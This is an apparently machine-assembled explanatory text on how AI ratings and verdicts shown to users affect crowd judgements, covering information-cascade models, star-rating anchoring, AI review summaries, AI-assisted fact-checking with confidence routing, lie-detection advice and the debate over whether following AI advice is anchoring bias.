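Before looking at the results, the operator also has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than another, because the decision-theoretic losses depend on it. Ground truth will usually be the most expensive field to collect, but the platform can limit the cost by collecting it for a random sample of items. Checking only the items where people and the AI disagreed would be cheaper, but it would miss the 60 posts in the example that both got wrong.

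## Theory: what happens when a whole crowd sees the same AI rating

The measures above treat each person's judgement as independent of everyone else's. But on many platforms, people can see how others judged an item before them, and those others may have seen the same AI signal. A *shared signal* is one AI output that a platform shows unchanged to everyone who judges an item. If it sways the first few people, it reaches later ones both directly and through those earlier votes. Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled how people learn from each other's choices, and their models help show how much information those votes provide.

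### How a crowd stops learning

*The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators on the Detection and Spread* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic laboratory experiment, which uses two urns. In Urn A, say, 70% of the balls are labelled "a" and 30% are labelled "b", while in Urn B the shares are reversed. The experimenter secretly picks an urn. Participants take turns to draw a ball, look at its label privately and announce which urn they think it came from. Everyone knows the earlier guesses, but nobody sees anyone else's ball.

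Suppose the first two people guess A, and that people go by their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced. Both must then have drawn an "a". The third person guesses A whichever ball she draws, because two "a" balls outweigh one "b". Her guess therefore reveals nothing about her ball, so the fourth person and everyone after that have the same evidence from earlier guesses as she did.

This is an *information cascade*. Each person has good reason to follow the others, but the group stops learning. With these urns, the crowd settles on the wrong urn 15.5% of the time, however many people join. If 1,000 people instead showed each other the balls they drew, they would almost never choose the wrong urn.

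### A shared AI signal before the first judgement

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to this model. People judge in turn whether a news story is true or fake, and half of all stories are true. Each person has a private impression that is right with probability q, independently of everyone else's. They also see all earlier judgements and an AI verdict that is right with probability α. They then choose the more likely answer.

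To combine these sources, the model uses log-odds, which turn the multiplication of probabilities into addition. A source that is right with probability p contributes this much evidence for its answer:

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A person's total evidence is then:

total = ± L(q) from their own impression ± L(α) from the AI + the evidence in earlier judgements

Evidence that the story is true counts as positive and evidence that it is fake counts as negative, and the person answers "true" if the total is positive. An impression that is right 70% of the time contributes 0.847. An AI that is right 60% of the time contributes 0.405, and one that is right 85% of the time contributes 1.735.

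Everything except the person's own impression is public. While the public evidence is weaker than 0.847 in either direction, each person's answer follows their private impression, so later users can infer that impression and add 0.847 to the public evidence or subtract it. Once the public evidence reaches 0.847, people give the same answer whatever they privately think, so their answers add nothing to the public evidence.

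The AI's evidence is already available when the first person judges. If the AI's accuracy α is at least as high as human accuracy q, the public evidence starts at or beyond the limit, so everyone follows the AI from the first judgement on and no private impression enters the record. Lu and colleagues call this comparison of α with q the *Gateway*. With human accuracy of 70%, an 85% AI is far past the limit, because its verdict carries as much evidence as about two private impressions (1.735 / 0.847).

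The threshold depends on how accurate people believe the AI is, so a platform could push its users past the threshold just by making the AI look more authoritative. It also depends on what people expect before they read the story. If they think 62% of stories are true, an AI that is right 59% of the time can start a cascade by answering "true", but it would need to be right 79% of the time to start one by answering "fake". If the AI gives a score instead of a verdict, then in the same theoretical model extreme scores can start cascades immediately, while other scores leave room for human judgement.

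### What 100 matching votes are worth

Suppose 100 people in a row agree with the 85%-accurate AI that a story is true. A naive reader treats each vote as an independent impression and adds up 100 × 0.847 in log-odds, which corresponds to odds of more than a trillion trillion trillion to one. A reader who knows that everyone saw the AI's verdict first counts only the AI's 1.735, because the votes add no evidence to that verdict. This gives odds of 5.7 to one, or an 85% chance that the story is true.

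With the AI that is right 60% of the time, the votes contain slightly more information. If all 100 people agree with the AI, their votes contain the evidence of its rating and one private impression, and the chance that they are right is 78%. If all 100 contradict it, their votes contain the evidence of two private impressions weighed against the AI's rating, and the chance is again about 78%.

Naive readers would overcount votes even without an AI, because ordinary cascades also produce agreement that adds no evidence. In the model, their overconfidence grows by the same amount per vote with or without AI. However, a strong AI reduces the human evidence behind the votes to zero. Lu and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose where such agreement comes from. For example, a platform could separately show the votes people cast before they saw the AI signal.

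Real readers may be less naive than this. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators When People Are Influenced*, had people judge health headlines after seeing an AI verdict, earlier participants' judgements and the opinion of a supposed expert. Part of the AI's influence came through those earlier judgements. But when most of the earlier participants agreed with the AI, people gave their judgements slightly less weight, as they should if those participants had partly copied the AI. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation.

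Votes can also be useful when they add no new evidence. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups that had the same public data. People in one group could also see each other's past choices. Those choices contained no extra information, yet the people who saw them chose the best option more often. Perfect reasoners would have gained nothing, so the choices probably helped people who had trouble interpreting the data. Votes might similarly help users who misread an AI signal, even when those votes provide no independent confirmation.

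### Preserving right verdicts and correcting wrong ones

Lu and colleagues judge a shared signal by two probabilities. *Preservation* is the chance that the crowd settles on the right answer when the AI is right, and *correction* is the chance that it does so when the AI is wrong. These correspond to the shares that the previous section used for individuals.

With the 60% AI, one agreement at the start is enough to settle the crowd in the AI's favour, but settling it against the AI takes two disagreements in a row. The public evidence starts at 0.405 in the AI's favour. If the first person agrees with the AI, the evidence rises to 1.253 and everyone else follows the AI. If the first person disagrees, the evidence falls to −0.442, slightly against the AI. A second disagreement then takes it to −1.289 and the crowd settles against the AI, while an agreement returns it to 0.405 and the process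 starts again.

When the AI is right, each person who still relies on their own impression agrees with it 70% of the time. Preservation, w, is the chance that the first person agrees, plus the chance that the first disagrees, the second agrees and the crowd then reaches the right answer from the starting point:

w = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × w, so w = 0.7 / 0.79 = 0.886

When the AI is wrong, people agree with it only 30% of the time. The crowd still ends up with the AI's wrong rating with probability 0.3 / 0.79, or 0.380, so it corrects the error with probability 0.620.

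| | 60% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the AI signal in private impressions | 0.48 | 2.05 |
| Average number of private impressions in the record | 1.6 if the AI is right, 2.2 if it is wrong | 0 |
| Preservation | 0.886 | 1 |
| Correction | 0.620 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy of the crowd | 78% | 85% |

Making the AI more accurate changes preservation and correction only when its accuracy crosses the threshold at which its rating outweighs a single private impression. People then defer to the AI and withhold impressions that could have overturned its rating, which raises preservation when the AI is right and lowers correction when it is wrong. Preservation and correction are the same for an AI that is right 51% of the time as for one that is right 69% of the time, because neither outweighs a single private impression.

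Because of this jump, a more accurate AI can make the crowd less accurate. If a platform improves its AI from 69% to 71% accuracy and users adjust their trust accordingly, the crowd's accuracy falls from 80% to 71%, because people stop contributing what they know. Following the AI from the start is better than treating it as weak evidence only if the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time, which the 85% AI barely is. If endorsing an AI's error is five times as bad as losing a correct verdict, that threshold rises to 96%.

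Misplaced trust can do more harm than this. If people treat an AI that is 55% accurate as if it were more accurate than they are, the crowd's accuracy drops from 77% to 55%. Distrusting a good AI usually does less harm, but it limits the crowd's accuracy to 88.6%, however good the AI becomes.

Whether a weak AI is better than none depends on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. Without AI, the second person faces a tie whenever their impression contradicts the first judgement. If they copy the first person, as Lu and colleagues assume, the crowd repeats one impression and is right 70% of the time. This rises to 75% if they toss a coin, and to 84.5% if they follow their own impression, as in the urn example. With an AI that is 60% accurate, the crowd is right 78% of the time. That is better than under the first two rules but worse than under the third, because the AI breaks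 the tie and the crowd settles after fewer impressions. The tie rule therefore matters a lot to an operator deciding whether to show a weak AI signal, although Lu and colleagues regard it as a technicality that leaves their main conclusions unchanged.

### An experiment with 480 sequences of judgements

Lu and colleagues reanalysed the first experiment from their 2022 paper to see how people weigh these sources in practice. In that experiment, 538 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged news stories about COVID-19. Half of the 40 stories were real and half fake, and the researchers told participants this. Each participant read ten stories. For each story, they gave an initial judgement, saw the final judgements of everyone before them in the sequence, and then gave their own final judgement. Most sequences had 11 participants, and none had fewer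 than nine.

There were three arms, each with 160 sequences:

- In the control arm, participants saw no AI signal.
- In the AI-before arm, they saw the AI's verdict with the story, before their initial judgement.
- In the AI-after arm, they saw it together with the earlier judgements, after their initial judgement.

The AI was a simple text classifier that the researchers had tuned to be right on 75% of the real stories and 75% of the fake ones. In a pilot study, people judging alone were right only about 51.5% of the time. Under the strict model, the AI's verdict was worth 18 private impressions, so everyone should have followed it. But the first person's final judgement matched the AI in about 65% of sequences in both AI arms, and every participant matched it in only 4% of AI-before sequences and 12% of AI-after sequences.

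The AI still had a clear effect. When the AI was right, the majority was right in 70.8% of sequences in both the AI-before and AI-after arms. When the AI was wrong, the majority was right in 32.5% of AI-before sequences and 37.5% of AI-after sequences, compared with about 54% in the control arm.

Lu and colleagues estimated how much weight people had given each source. In the AI-after arm, the AI's verdict had 0.49 times the weight of a person's own impression (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). This ratio compares two kinds of evidence, unlike the weight of advice in the previous section. The average participant was therefore below the threshold and still contributed some private information. The AI's verdict had as much weight as about 3.5 extra peer votes in the margin between "real" and "fake" in the AI-after arm, and about 6.1 in the AI-before arm.

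Lu and colleagues conclude that people anchor more strongly on an AI they see first, but other results from the same data cast doubt on this. The first people in each sequence, who had no peers to follow, matched the AI equally often in both arms. The estimated weight on the AI was also similar, at 0.47 in the AI-before arm and 0.42 in the AI-after arm, while the weight on peers was about a third lower in the AI-before arm. If people's choices were equally noisy in both arms, the higher ratio of AI weight to peer weight in the AI-before arm mostly reflects less attention to peers. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that timing made no clear difference to the accuracy of individuals or majorities.

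People varied widely around this average. About 46% of participants in the AI-after arm gave their own impression much more weight than the AI. About 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as themselves, which puts them past the threshold. The statistical model couldn't clearly classify the remaining 34%. The 20% is a rough estimate because the arm had fewer than 200 people, each making about ten judgements, but it suggests that some users will follow an AI immediately even when most don't.

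The 2022 paper gives only mixed support for the idea that crowds amplify an AI's influence. In its first experiment, the AI's effect on the majority neither grew nor shrank as more people joined a sequence. Its second experiment included both people who could see others' judgements and people who judged alone. An AI signal shown before people formed their own view had a larger effect on those who could see others' judgements.

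In one comparison, the model's formulas come close to the observed results. For people who are right 51.5% of the time and give the AI less weight than their own judgement, the formulas give a preservation of 0.69 and a correction of 0.35. The observed majorities were right in 71% and 35% of sequences, respectively. But the fit may be a coincidence, because participants gave a peer's judgement only about 15% of the weight of their own impression, whereas people in the model give an informative peer judgement full weight.

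### Different AI signals, expert review and delay

A platform has to change more than the strength of the signal to raise correction without lowering preservation. Lu and colleagues simulated two ways to do this in crowds of 60 people with a private accuracy of 70%.

One option is to give users different AI predictions, each with independent errors. Even someone who follows their AI then gives the next person new information. When users overtrust an AI that is 85% accurate, this raises correction from 0 to about 0.97 without reducing preservation. Lu and colleagues also simulated a mixed crowd in which 60% of people gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. Different predictions raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99% with the stronger AI, and from 77% to 88% with an AI that was 60% accurate.

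Part of this gain comes from having more AI evidence, not from better use of human judgement. The majority of just three independent 85% predictions is right 94% of the time before any human sees the story, so a platform that had such predictions could combine them itself. Independence is also hard to achieve, because models that learn from similar data may fail on the same stories. One place to look for that similarity is AI-written conference reviews, which a later section covers. Showing users different models doesn't help on stories where all the models make the same mistake. Even with independent predictions, a cascade eventually forms, so the crowd still ignores most of what its members know.

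The other remedy is to call in an expert when consensus forms slowly. In the model, people resist a wrong AI verdict for longer than a right one, so a slow consensus suggests that the verdict may be wrong. If users still weigh their own impressions, a review by an expert who is always right can raise preservation to 1 and correction to about 0.7.

The basic model gives the same figures if the platform calls the expert whenever the first person contradicts the AI. The only errors left are the 30% of the AI's mistakes that the first person endorses. But with an AI that is right 60% of the time, the expert would have to review 46% of all stories, which few platforms could afford. Waiting longer before calling the expert would save money but give a less reliable warning that the AI is wrong. After two judgements, the crowd is still undecided in 21% of cases, both when the AI is right and when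 it is wrong, so indecision at that point doesn't help the platform tell which is true.

Expert review does nothing if everyone overtrusts the AI, because users agree immediately and the platform never calls the expert. In the mixed crowd with the 85% AI, the simulated platform called the expert for only 13% of stories, and correction rose from 0.19 to 0.31. Lu and colleagues note that expert review helps least in the cases where a shared signal is most dangerous. The mixed crowd is a harsh test, since 40% of its users overtrust the AI, compared with the 20% they found in the experiment.

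Showing the AI signal later is a simpler change, but it creates a different problem. If a crowd has settled on an answer without AI and the platform then adds the 85% AI's verdict, everyone who arrives afterwards follows the AI. The vote total still reflects the earlier crowd until more than half of the votes come from people who saw the AI, so the published majority can contradict every current user's vote.

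If the platform waits long enough before introducing the AI, the recorded majority is right 70% of the time regardless of the AI. A strong AI introduced late is worse than a weak AI shown from the start on preservation (0.70 versus 0.886) but better on correction (0.70 versus 0.620), although Lu and colleagues consider it worse on both.

### Where the assumptions matter

The data suggest that the model is wrong to assume people form their impressions independently. Across the 40 stories, the share of judgements that matched the AI ranged from 12% to 100%, and the variation between stories was about 3.3 times what chance would produce. About a third of sequences went against the AI, whether or not it was right. Some stories apparently looked true or false to almost everyone. If a false story convinces 70% of readers, adding more independent voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong,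 and an AI that contradicts them may be the best hope of correcting the error.

An equally serious limitation is that participants were right only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. They had almost no knowledge to contribute, so the experiment can't show how much a platform loses when a knowledgeable crowd defers to an AI. The 2025 follow-up used similarly difficult material, and people's accuracy in its pilot study was mostly between 50% and 60%. Experienced Wikipedia editors or moderators might know much more about the items they judge and might weigh an AI differently. The figures 0.49, 3.5 and 6.1 come from one set of COVID-19 stories and one pool of paid workers, so a platform should not use them as estimates for its own users.

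The model also assumes that the AI is independent of the crowd. That assumption fits a classifier that reads only the news story, but not an AI that summarizes user reviews, as Apple's does. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models an AI that builds its signal from people's current beliefs and feeds it back to them. In that model, the AI improves learning if it moves the long-run consensus closer to what people would believe if they pooled all their private information, and worsens learning if it moves the consensus further away. An operator can't treat agreement between such an AI and its users as confirmation, because each has influenced the other.

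Finally, every story in the model is either true or fake. Many real posts are partly true, or accurate but misleading, and users may disagree about which of those matters. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) considers a crowd trying to put items in the correct order. Herding can occur separately for each pair of items, after which further comparisons of that pair add no information. The paper examines whether the crowd can still identify the top items, so the damage from a cascade may depend on how much of the ranking a platform needs.

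### How a displayed average can settle in more than one place

Star ratings need a different model, because people can move part of the way towards what they see. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, assume that each user has a private rating r, sees the average x of all earlier ratings, and submits:

submitted rating = λx + (1 − λ)r

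Here λ is the weight the user gives to the displayed average, from 0 to 1. The displayed average rises when new ratings average more than x and falls when they average less, so it can settle only where the average new rating equals x.

If λ is unrelated to people's private ratings, the displayed average ends up at the true mean, which is the average that people would have given independently. A few fake ratings at the start make no lasting difference. But if people with different opinions are also differently influenced, the result is biased:

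long-run average = true mean − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − mean λ)

The covariance, Cov(λ, r), is positive if people with higher private ratings are more easily influenced and negative if they are less easily influenced. Suppose half of an app's users would give it 5 stars and half would give it 3, so the true mean is 4. The satisfied users give the displayed average a weight of 0.2, but the less satisfied ones are unsure of themselves and give it a weight of 0.6. The covariance is −0.2 and the mean weight is 0.4, so the average settles at 4.33. The bias can differ between apps, so a worse app can end up rated above a better one.

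Several stable outcomes become possible when λ also depends on how far the displayed average is from a person's own opinion. Suppose half the users would give an app 5 stars and the other half would give it 1, so the true mean is 3. People give the displayed average a weight of 0.2 if it is within two stars of their own rating. If it is further away, they suspect that their experience was unusual and give the average a weight of 0.8.

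If early ratings push the average above 3, it settles at 4.2. The satisfied users then submit 4.84 on average and the dissatisfied ones 3.56, which keeps the overall average at 4.2. If early ratings push the average below 3, it settles at 1.8 for the same reason. Both outcomes are stable, so the same app with the same users can end up with either rating, depending on who rated it first.

More than one stable outcome is possible only if people are more influenced by an average that is far from their own view. Kontalexi and colleagues prove that if influence steadily weakens with distance, there is only one. (In one caption they describe the simulated influence as weakening with distance, but their formula makes it grow.) Opinions also have to be polarised. In their simulations with a true mean of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, two stable outcomes appeared only when private ratings clustered strongly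 at the extremes. With less polarised opinions there was only one stable outcome, but it still differed from 0.7. These results are theoretical, and Kontalexi and colleagues call for experiments to establish how influence depends on distance in practice.

Under the same equation, a fixed AI rating can be more harmful than a displayed average. Suppose an app's true mean is 4, an AI rates it 2, and all users give the rating they see a weight of 0.4. If they see the average of earlier ratings, that average eventually reaches 4. If they always see the AI's 2, their ratings average 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, however many people rate the app. A platform could instead use the AI's rating as a starting value and let users' ratings replace it. The AI's error would then fade if there is only one stable outcome, but in the polarised example the AI's opening rating could determine whether the app's average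 moves towards 1.8 or 4.2.

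## Controlled experiments: how people's ratings move when an AI rating is shown

The last example assumed that a low AI rating pulls people's ratings down as strongly as a high one pulls them up. Psychologists call this pull *anchoring*. People start from a value they have just seen and don't move far enough from it. In a controlled experiment, the researcher decides what each participant sees and can therefore test whether the pull is equally strong in both directions.

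### High anchors and low anchors

In one such test, *Visual and Social Anchoring in a Framed Online Rating Experiment* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2025) found that it was not. The study divided online participants into five groups. Three gave consumer ratings after seeing an anchor, which was a visual cue rather than a number and was high, low or derived from other people. A fourth gave ratings without an anchor, and a fifth did the same underlying task without the story about consumer ratings. An earlier version of the study, *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (2023), describes that task as a variation of the slider task, a standard exercise in which people drag on-screen sliders to given positions.

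People who saw a high anchor gave higher ratings than those who saw none. Social anchors, which came from other people, also raised ratings, but only because some of them were high. Low anchors had no effect, whether social or not.

This experiment didn't use AI, and people may treat a rating differently when they know it came from a machine. But if people respond to AI ratings the same way, the effects of the AI's errors won't cancel out. Suppose an AI rates apps one star too high as often as one star too low. Its average error is zero, but only the high ratings would influence people, so the average user rating would rise. An operator can check for this by calculating the weight of advice separately for items the AI rated higher than the person initially did and items it rated lower.

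### Summaries that changed the tone of a review

AI output can also affect decisions without including a rating. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego report that people are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

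In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either original reviews or AI summaries of reviews for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals, a difference of 32 percentage points and a relative increase of 62%. In replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues add that readers of the summaries would pay 4.5% more. These are stated intentions, since nobody spent any money.

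The researchers had deliberately chosen summaries that wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. This was a reasonable way to test whether a change of tone can alter a decision, and the results show that it can. But they don't show what AI summaries do on average, because such changes are uncommon. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), each of four models turned a neutral or negative Amazon review positive in about 4% of summaries. If those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average rise would be about 1.3 points. The models more often turned a positive review neutral or negative, in 7% to 23% of summaries, so the overall effect on sales could be negative.

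The design also doesn't show why the summaries had their effect. Participants read either an original review or a distorted summary, and no group read a faithful summary, so some of the difference might come from the summaries being shorter or better written than the reviews. An operator who repeats the experiment should add that third group and choose the summaries at random.

Alessa and colleagues also report that summaries changed the tone of the source in 26.42% of cases, on average across six models and two kinds of text (product reviews and news interviews). For the reviews alone, their figures average about 22%. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each text as positive, neutral or negative. In a check on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time, so some of the apparent changes are probably labelling errors. One peer reviewer objected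 that without a comparison with human summarisers, nobody can tell whether the models distort reviews more than people would.

The same paper reports a 60% hallucination rate from a separate test without human participants. The researchers collected 2,801 descriptions of political news that appeared after the models' training data ended, wrote a negated version of each, and asked models whether each description was true. Their strict measure counts a pair as correct only if the model accepts the true version and rejects the false one, so random guessing would score 25%. Llama-3-8B scored 21% and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 13%. Their scores were only slightly higher on news from 2016 to 2020, at 26% and 19%, so a lack of recent information explains little of their poor performance.

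This test measures whether models can check news from memory, not how often review summaries contain invented facts, and the 70 shoppers never saw the answers. A platform therefore can't combine the 60% and the 32% to estimate how many customers are misled by hallucinations. The models were also either small or already old when the paper appeared, so a platform would need to measure both rates again for its own system.

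### Help that made fact-checkers more accurate

Platforms more often want AI to help people reach a correct verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, as part of Google DeepMind's research on *amplified oversight*, the use of AI to help people supervise other AI systems. Their raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The researchers used existing labels from more careful human raters as ground truth.

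The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict.

In the first wave, 475 paid participants rated the sentences without help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict was right on 80.6% of sentences, and the AI on 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. *Confidence-based routing*, in which people decide the sentences the AI is unsure about and the AI decides the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

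The second wave tested whether the AI could help people with those difficult sentences. Jain and colleagues divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. Unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time on the 280 sentences. Only showing people the AI's search results and quoted evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%.

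Most other kinds of help made little difference on average, but they did affect people's judgements. This becomes visible when the results are split by whether the AI's verdict was right:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
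| Verdict only | Clearly higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Clearly higher | Clearly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Clearly lower |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

The raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict gained the most accuracy when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out on sentences that the AI got wrong about 40% of the time, so an operator who looked only at average accuracy might conclude that raters had ignored the AI.

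The evidence-only result is promising but has some problems. The unaided group's two figures imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, not the reported 69.3%, so the table may either overstate the benefit of the evidence or understate its harm. "No clear change" also doesn't rule out a small harm. And as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, the AI's evidence may have been sound even when its verdict was wrong, so the raters who saw only the evidence may not have seen anything misleading in those cases.

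### How much routing adds, and the errors it misses

Jain and colleagues tested evidence and routing together by recruiting 264 people to rate the 280 sentences the AI was less confident about, with its evidence shown. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of these sentences. This raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% when unaided raters handled them.

Part of this two-point gain may come from practice. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the assisted ratings came later, from a pool that included people who had already done the task. In a third wave, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and routing with unaided raters reached 90.3%. Showing the AI's evidence no longer gave a clear benefit, and showing its full output, with verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. An operator running such a test should keep an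 unaided group throughout to avoid crediting the AI with what raters have learned.

The researchers also measured accuracy on the same sentences they had used to choose the 62% threshold, which tends to overstate accuracy. An operator can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of items and measuring accuracy on another.

Routing also limits which errors people can catch. At 87.7% accuracy, the AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these errors were in sentences that went to people, and the other 125 or so were among the AI's more confident verdicts, which the system would accept without human review. About 167 errors remained at 91.3% accuracy, and raters had no chance to notice about three quarters of them. A platform that uses routing should therefore also send raters a random sample of the confident verdicts and shouldn't describe the results as human-checked.

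Routing works only if the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy and people do better than the AI where its confidence is low. Both conditions held here, but either can fail when the model or the raters change.

### People who departed from confident accusations

Most forms of help that included a verdict made Jain's raters rely on the AI too much, but in a different task people seemed to rely on AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of experiences such as surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines were true or lies. Each participant read ten accounts, each shown with the judgement of a fictitious lie-detection AI. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 89% for one group and 54% for the other, and participants knew the accuracy for their group.

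The AI and the participants rated each account on a sliding scale, converted to run from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). On average, participants rated accounts 19 points more truthful than the AI did when it called them lies, but only 5 points less truthful when it called them true. For accounts the AI called lies, the gap was 22 points when the AI was less accurate and 17 when it was more accurate. This gap also grew with the AI's confidence that the account was a lie.

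Loconte and colleagues suggest several reasons. People generally assume that others are telling the truth, and accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. Participants who thought they could outperform the AI also tended to depart further from it. Reluctance to accuse could also matter in content moderation, where an AI signal often amounts to an accusation against a user. An operator should therefore report separately how people respond when the AI flags an item and when it clears one.

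Participants advised by the 89% AI were less accurate than the AI because they departed from its ratings. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen true account would be rated higher than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is pure guessing. The 89% AI scored 0.90 and the participants it advised scored 0.76. The 54% AI scored 0.54 and its participants scored 0.57, which is not a clear difference. Participants did use the better AI's ratings, because otherwise the two groups would have performed about equally well.

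The finding that people rejected the AI more when it was more confident is less certain. Suppose a participant would have answered 60 unaided and always moves halfway towards the AI's rating. If the AI's rating is 40, she answers 50, which is 10 points away from it. If the AI's rating is 0, she answers 30, which is 30 points away. She seems to reject the more confident accusation more by this measure, even though it moved her three times as far and her weight of advice is 0.5 both times. Loconte and colleagues recorded no initial judgements and had no group without AI, so they can't tell whether confident accusations had less influence or only left more room for disagreement.

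The AI's confidence also didn't predict its accuracy, because the researchers had assigned it at random. In Jain's experiment it did, so a platform whose confidence scores are similarly reliable can't assume that its raters would respond as Loconte's did.

The same habit could explain both experiments' results, although they seem to point in opposite directions. People who give an AI's verdict only partial weight will rely on it too much when it is less accurate than they are, and too little when it is more accurate. Jain's raters were more accurate than the AI on the sentences in question. Loconte's participants were probably much less accurate than the AI, which was right 89% of the time, since earlier research found that people detect lies at about chance. Before trying to change how much its raters trust the AI, an operator needs to know whether they are more accurate than it is.

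### Is moving towards the AI a bias?

Researchers disagree about whether people are wrong to move towards an AI's answer. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding fast and slow*, treated this as anchoring bias, which they thought stops people from considering alternatives. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, replied that following a good adviser is rational, and that people more often follow AI too little than too much.

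Collins cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which covered 370 effect sizes from 106 studies. It found that people and AI working together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, although they more often did better on creative tasks. Jain and colleagues note that it also found combining the two was more likely to help where people were already better than the AI. Confidence-based routing is designed to find such cases.

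The meta-analysis is now partly out of date, because its experiments used AI systems from 2024 or earlier. Its main comparison also doesn't measure AI influence, because advice can improve people's judgement and still leave the human-AI combination less accurate than the AI alone, as in the earlier example with 1,000 posts.

Rastogi and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which workers predicted from personal and school data whether students would pass a class. In the first, the researchers told workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples on which it was that accurate. They then reversed eight of the AI's predictions in the 36 test cases, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Workers had between 10 and 25 seconds per case, and those with 25 seconds disagreed more often with the reversed predictions. Rastogi and colleagues took this as a sign that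 extra time reduces anchoring, but Collins notes that the effect is barely statistically significant.

In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained the AI without three useful facts that the workers could see, such as how long a student studied. They again told workers that the AI was 85% accurate, although it was only about 60% accurate. One group worked without AI. The other four had AI help under different time limits, and one of those four also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. When the AI was wrong, the group without it was more accurate than all the others, which the researchers count as evidence that anchoring does harm.

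Collins objects that the workers had good reason to trust the AI, because the researchers had told them it was accurate and shown them examples that seemed to confirm it. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman used a number that carried no information. They rigged a wheel to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. An AI that is right more often than chance does provide information, so ignoring it means discarding evidence.

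When the AI was right, every group that saw its advice did markedly better than the group that didn't. Whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, so overall accuracy was about the same in every group. Either side's account could explain this average, because harmful anchoring on some cases and sensible trust on others would together produce it.

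Splitting the results by whether the AI was right makes it possible to weigh one against the other. If the AI is right on a share *p* of items, and its advice raises accuracy by *g* points on those and lowers it by *l* points on the rest, then:

average benefit = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

Suppose the advice adds 15 points when it is right and subtracts 20 when it is wrong. The average benefit is then 9.75 points if the AI is right 85% of the time, but only 1 point if it is right 60% of the time, even though people respond to the advice in the same way. Rastogi's workers were in the second situation, though they had reason to think they were in the first.

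The split also shows whether people follow good advice more often than bad. If they don't, the AI influences them regardless of the quality of its advice, which is closer to what Rastogi and colleagues fear. But even this can't be called a bias without knowing whether people could have distinguished good advice from bad and what the platform had told them about the AI. An operator that advertises an AI as 85% accurate when it is right 60% of the time should correct that claim before trying to change how raters respond to the AI.

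Collins seems right that "anchoring bias" poorly describes what these workers did. His broader claim that people usually follow AI too little depends on the AI being better than they are. His evidence is a reanalysis of an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in which people could modify a statistical model's forecasts. Participants who could make small adjustments did about as well as the unmodified model, while those who could change ten forecasts made them less accurate. But on the sentences that were difficult for Jain's AI, people were more accurate than the AI, and deferring to it more would have made their ratings worse. A platform's queue may contain both items on which the AI is more accurate and items on which people are, so the platform should calculate the split separately for items with high and low AI confidence.

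### How participants differ from a platform's users

Jain and Loconte each recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Jain's group screened its participants for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Loconte's participants received £1.80, and half finished within about 16 minutes. Like the workers who judged COVID-19 stories, these participants may have cared or known less about the subject than a platform's own volunteers. A good AI signal can help less knowledgeable raters more, but they are also less able to spot a bad one.

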